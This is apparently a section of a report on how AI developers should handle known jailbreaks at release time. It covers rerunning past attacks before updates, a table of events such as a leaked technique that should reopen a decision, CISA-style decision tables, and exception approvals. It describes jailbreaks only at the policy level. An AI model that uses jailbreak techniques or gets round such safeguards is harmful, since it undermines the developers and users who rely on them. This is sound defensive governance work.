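Any update to the model or its safeguards can undo earlier fixes, and Fable 5.1 may have been less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor. Before releasing each update, the developer should rerun every attack that has worked, including those it has fixed, along with a sample of harmless requests. If a fix is supposed to block a technique 99% of the time, about 300 attempts without a success would support that claim, but 20 would be too few.

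A company that builds on someone else's model should run its own tests before it switches to a new version. It can first check public results for signs of trouble. Gray Swan (2026) worked with Nvidia on 12 benchmarks for business users, which cover areas such as cybersecurity and data protection, and it publishes the results. These results don't show how the model will behave in a company's own product, such as a bank's tool with its own instructions and access to accounts.

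Before the release, the team should list the other events that should reopen the decision, while nobody yet has a reason to play them down.

| Event | Why it matters | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The technique becomes public | Many more people can use it | Restrict the affected requests and search past conversations for earlier use |
| The repair deadline passes | The release depended on a fix | Turn off the affected function or limit who can use it |
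| Someone combines the technique with another | Two medium techniques may together enable a whole attack | Rate the combination |
| The model gets new tools or new users | The answers about tools and access are out of date | Answer the six questions again before making the change |
| Someone finds real misuse | There is now evidence about what attackers do | Update the estimate of expected misuse |
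| Other tools catch up | The jailbreak gives attackers less that is new | Consider relaxing the conditions |

CISA's table is a good model for the first response. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw that gives them total control of a system that outsiders can reach, an agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. Similarly, blocking a leaked jailbreak deals only with future attempts. The developer also needs to find out who used it before the leak became known, which is possible only if the developer kept the conversations.

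The last row matters because conditions are easier to add than to remove. If weaker models can now do everything the jailbreak made possible, the developer is refusing thousands of harmless requests for very little benefit.

### A fixed cut-off or case-by-case judgement

A developer could avoid much of this work by setting a fixed limit, such as refusing to release any model with a known jailbreak rated medium or higher. The main advantage is that the developer chooses the limit before it knows the result, because a team that has spent months on a model and is close to launch can nearly always find a reason to accept a particular jailbreak. Outsiders also know what to expect and can check whether the developer kept its word. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent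 audits and clear authority over decisions.

But the office-software jailbreak shows the problem with a cut-off based only on severity. Banning release at medium would keep the hosted assistant and the bank's tool off the market for little benefit, while allowing it would let the developer publish the open weights before it knew what the model could do without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies struggle to set thresholds for advanced cyber risks and to tell when a model has reached them. A cut-off also gives reviewers a reason to score a borderline technique one point lower.

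Fixed limits work better as a minimum. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* describes the group's Minimal Standard as "a floor, not a ceiling". Competitors already have the defences it requires, so a company whose model fails can decide to fix it without first estimating misuse. A model that passes must still go through the six questions.

Above that minimum, a developer can write its own decision table, as CISA did. One row might forbid publishing the weights of any model that could do severe harm without safeguards. Another might allow a hosted release with a medium-rated jailbreak if engineers can restrict the affected requests within a day. The developer commits in advance, as it would with a cut-off, but the decision depends on the deployment as well as the score.

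Someone still has to supply accurate answers to a table's questions. VulnCheck, a security company that sells this kind of information, reports that only 45.8% of catalogued software flaws have the SSVC data that CISA's table requires, so agencies have to assess the rest themselves. Developers have even less data on jailbreaks. Yes-or-no questions also lose detail. Securin notes that CISA's version no longer has a separate category for flaws with public demonstration code but no known attacks, and for a jailbreak, that is the stage at which a developer might still prevent harm.

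The table will sometimes give a bad answer, so a developer needs a way to make exceptions. A release team should be able to be stricter than the table without asking anyone. To be more lenient, it should need written reasons and the approval of a senior person who isn't responsible for the launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar rule for severity grades, in which leaders must approve any departure from an independent expert's assessment and the company publishes how often this happens. If a company reported exceptions for half of its releases, outsiders would know that its table had little effect.
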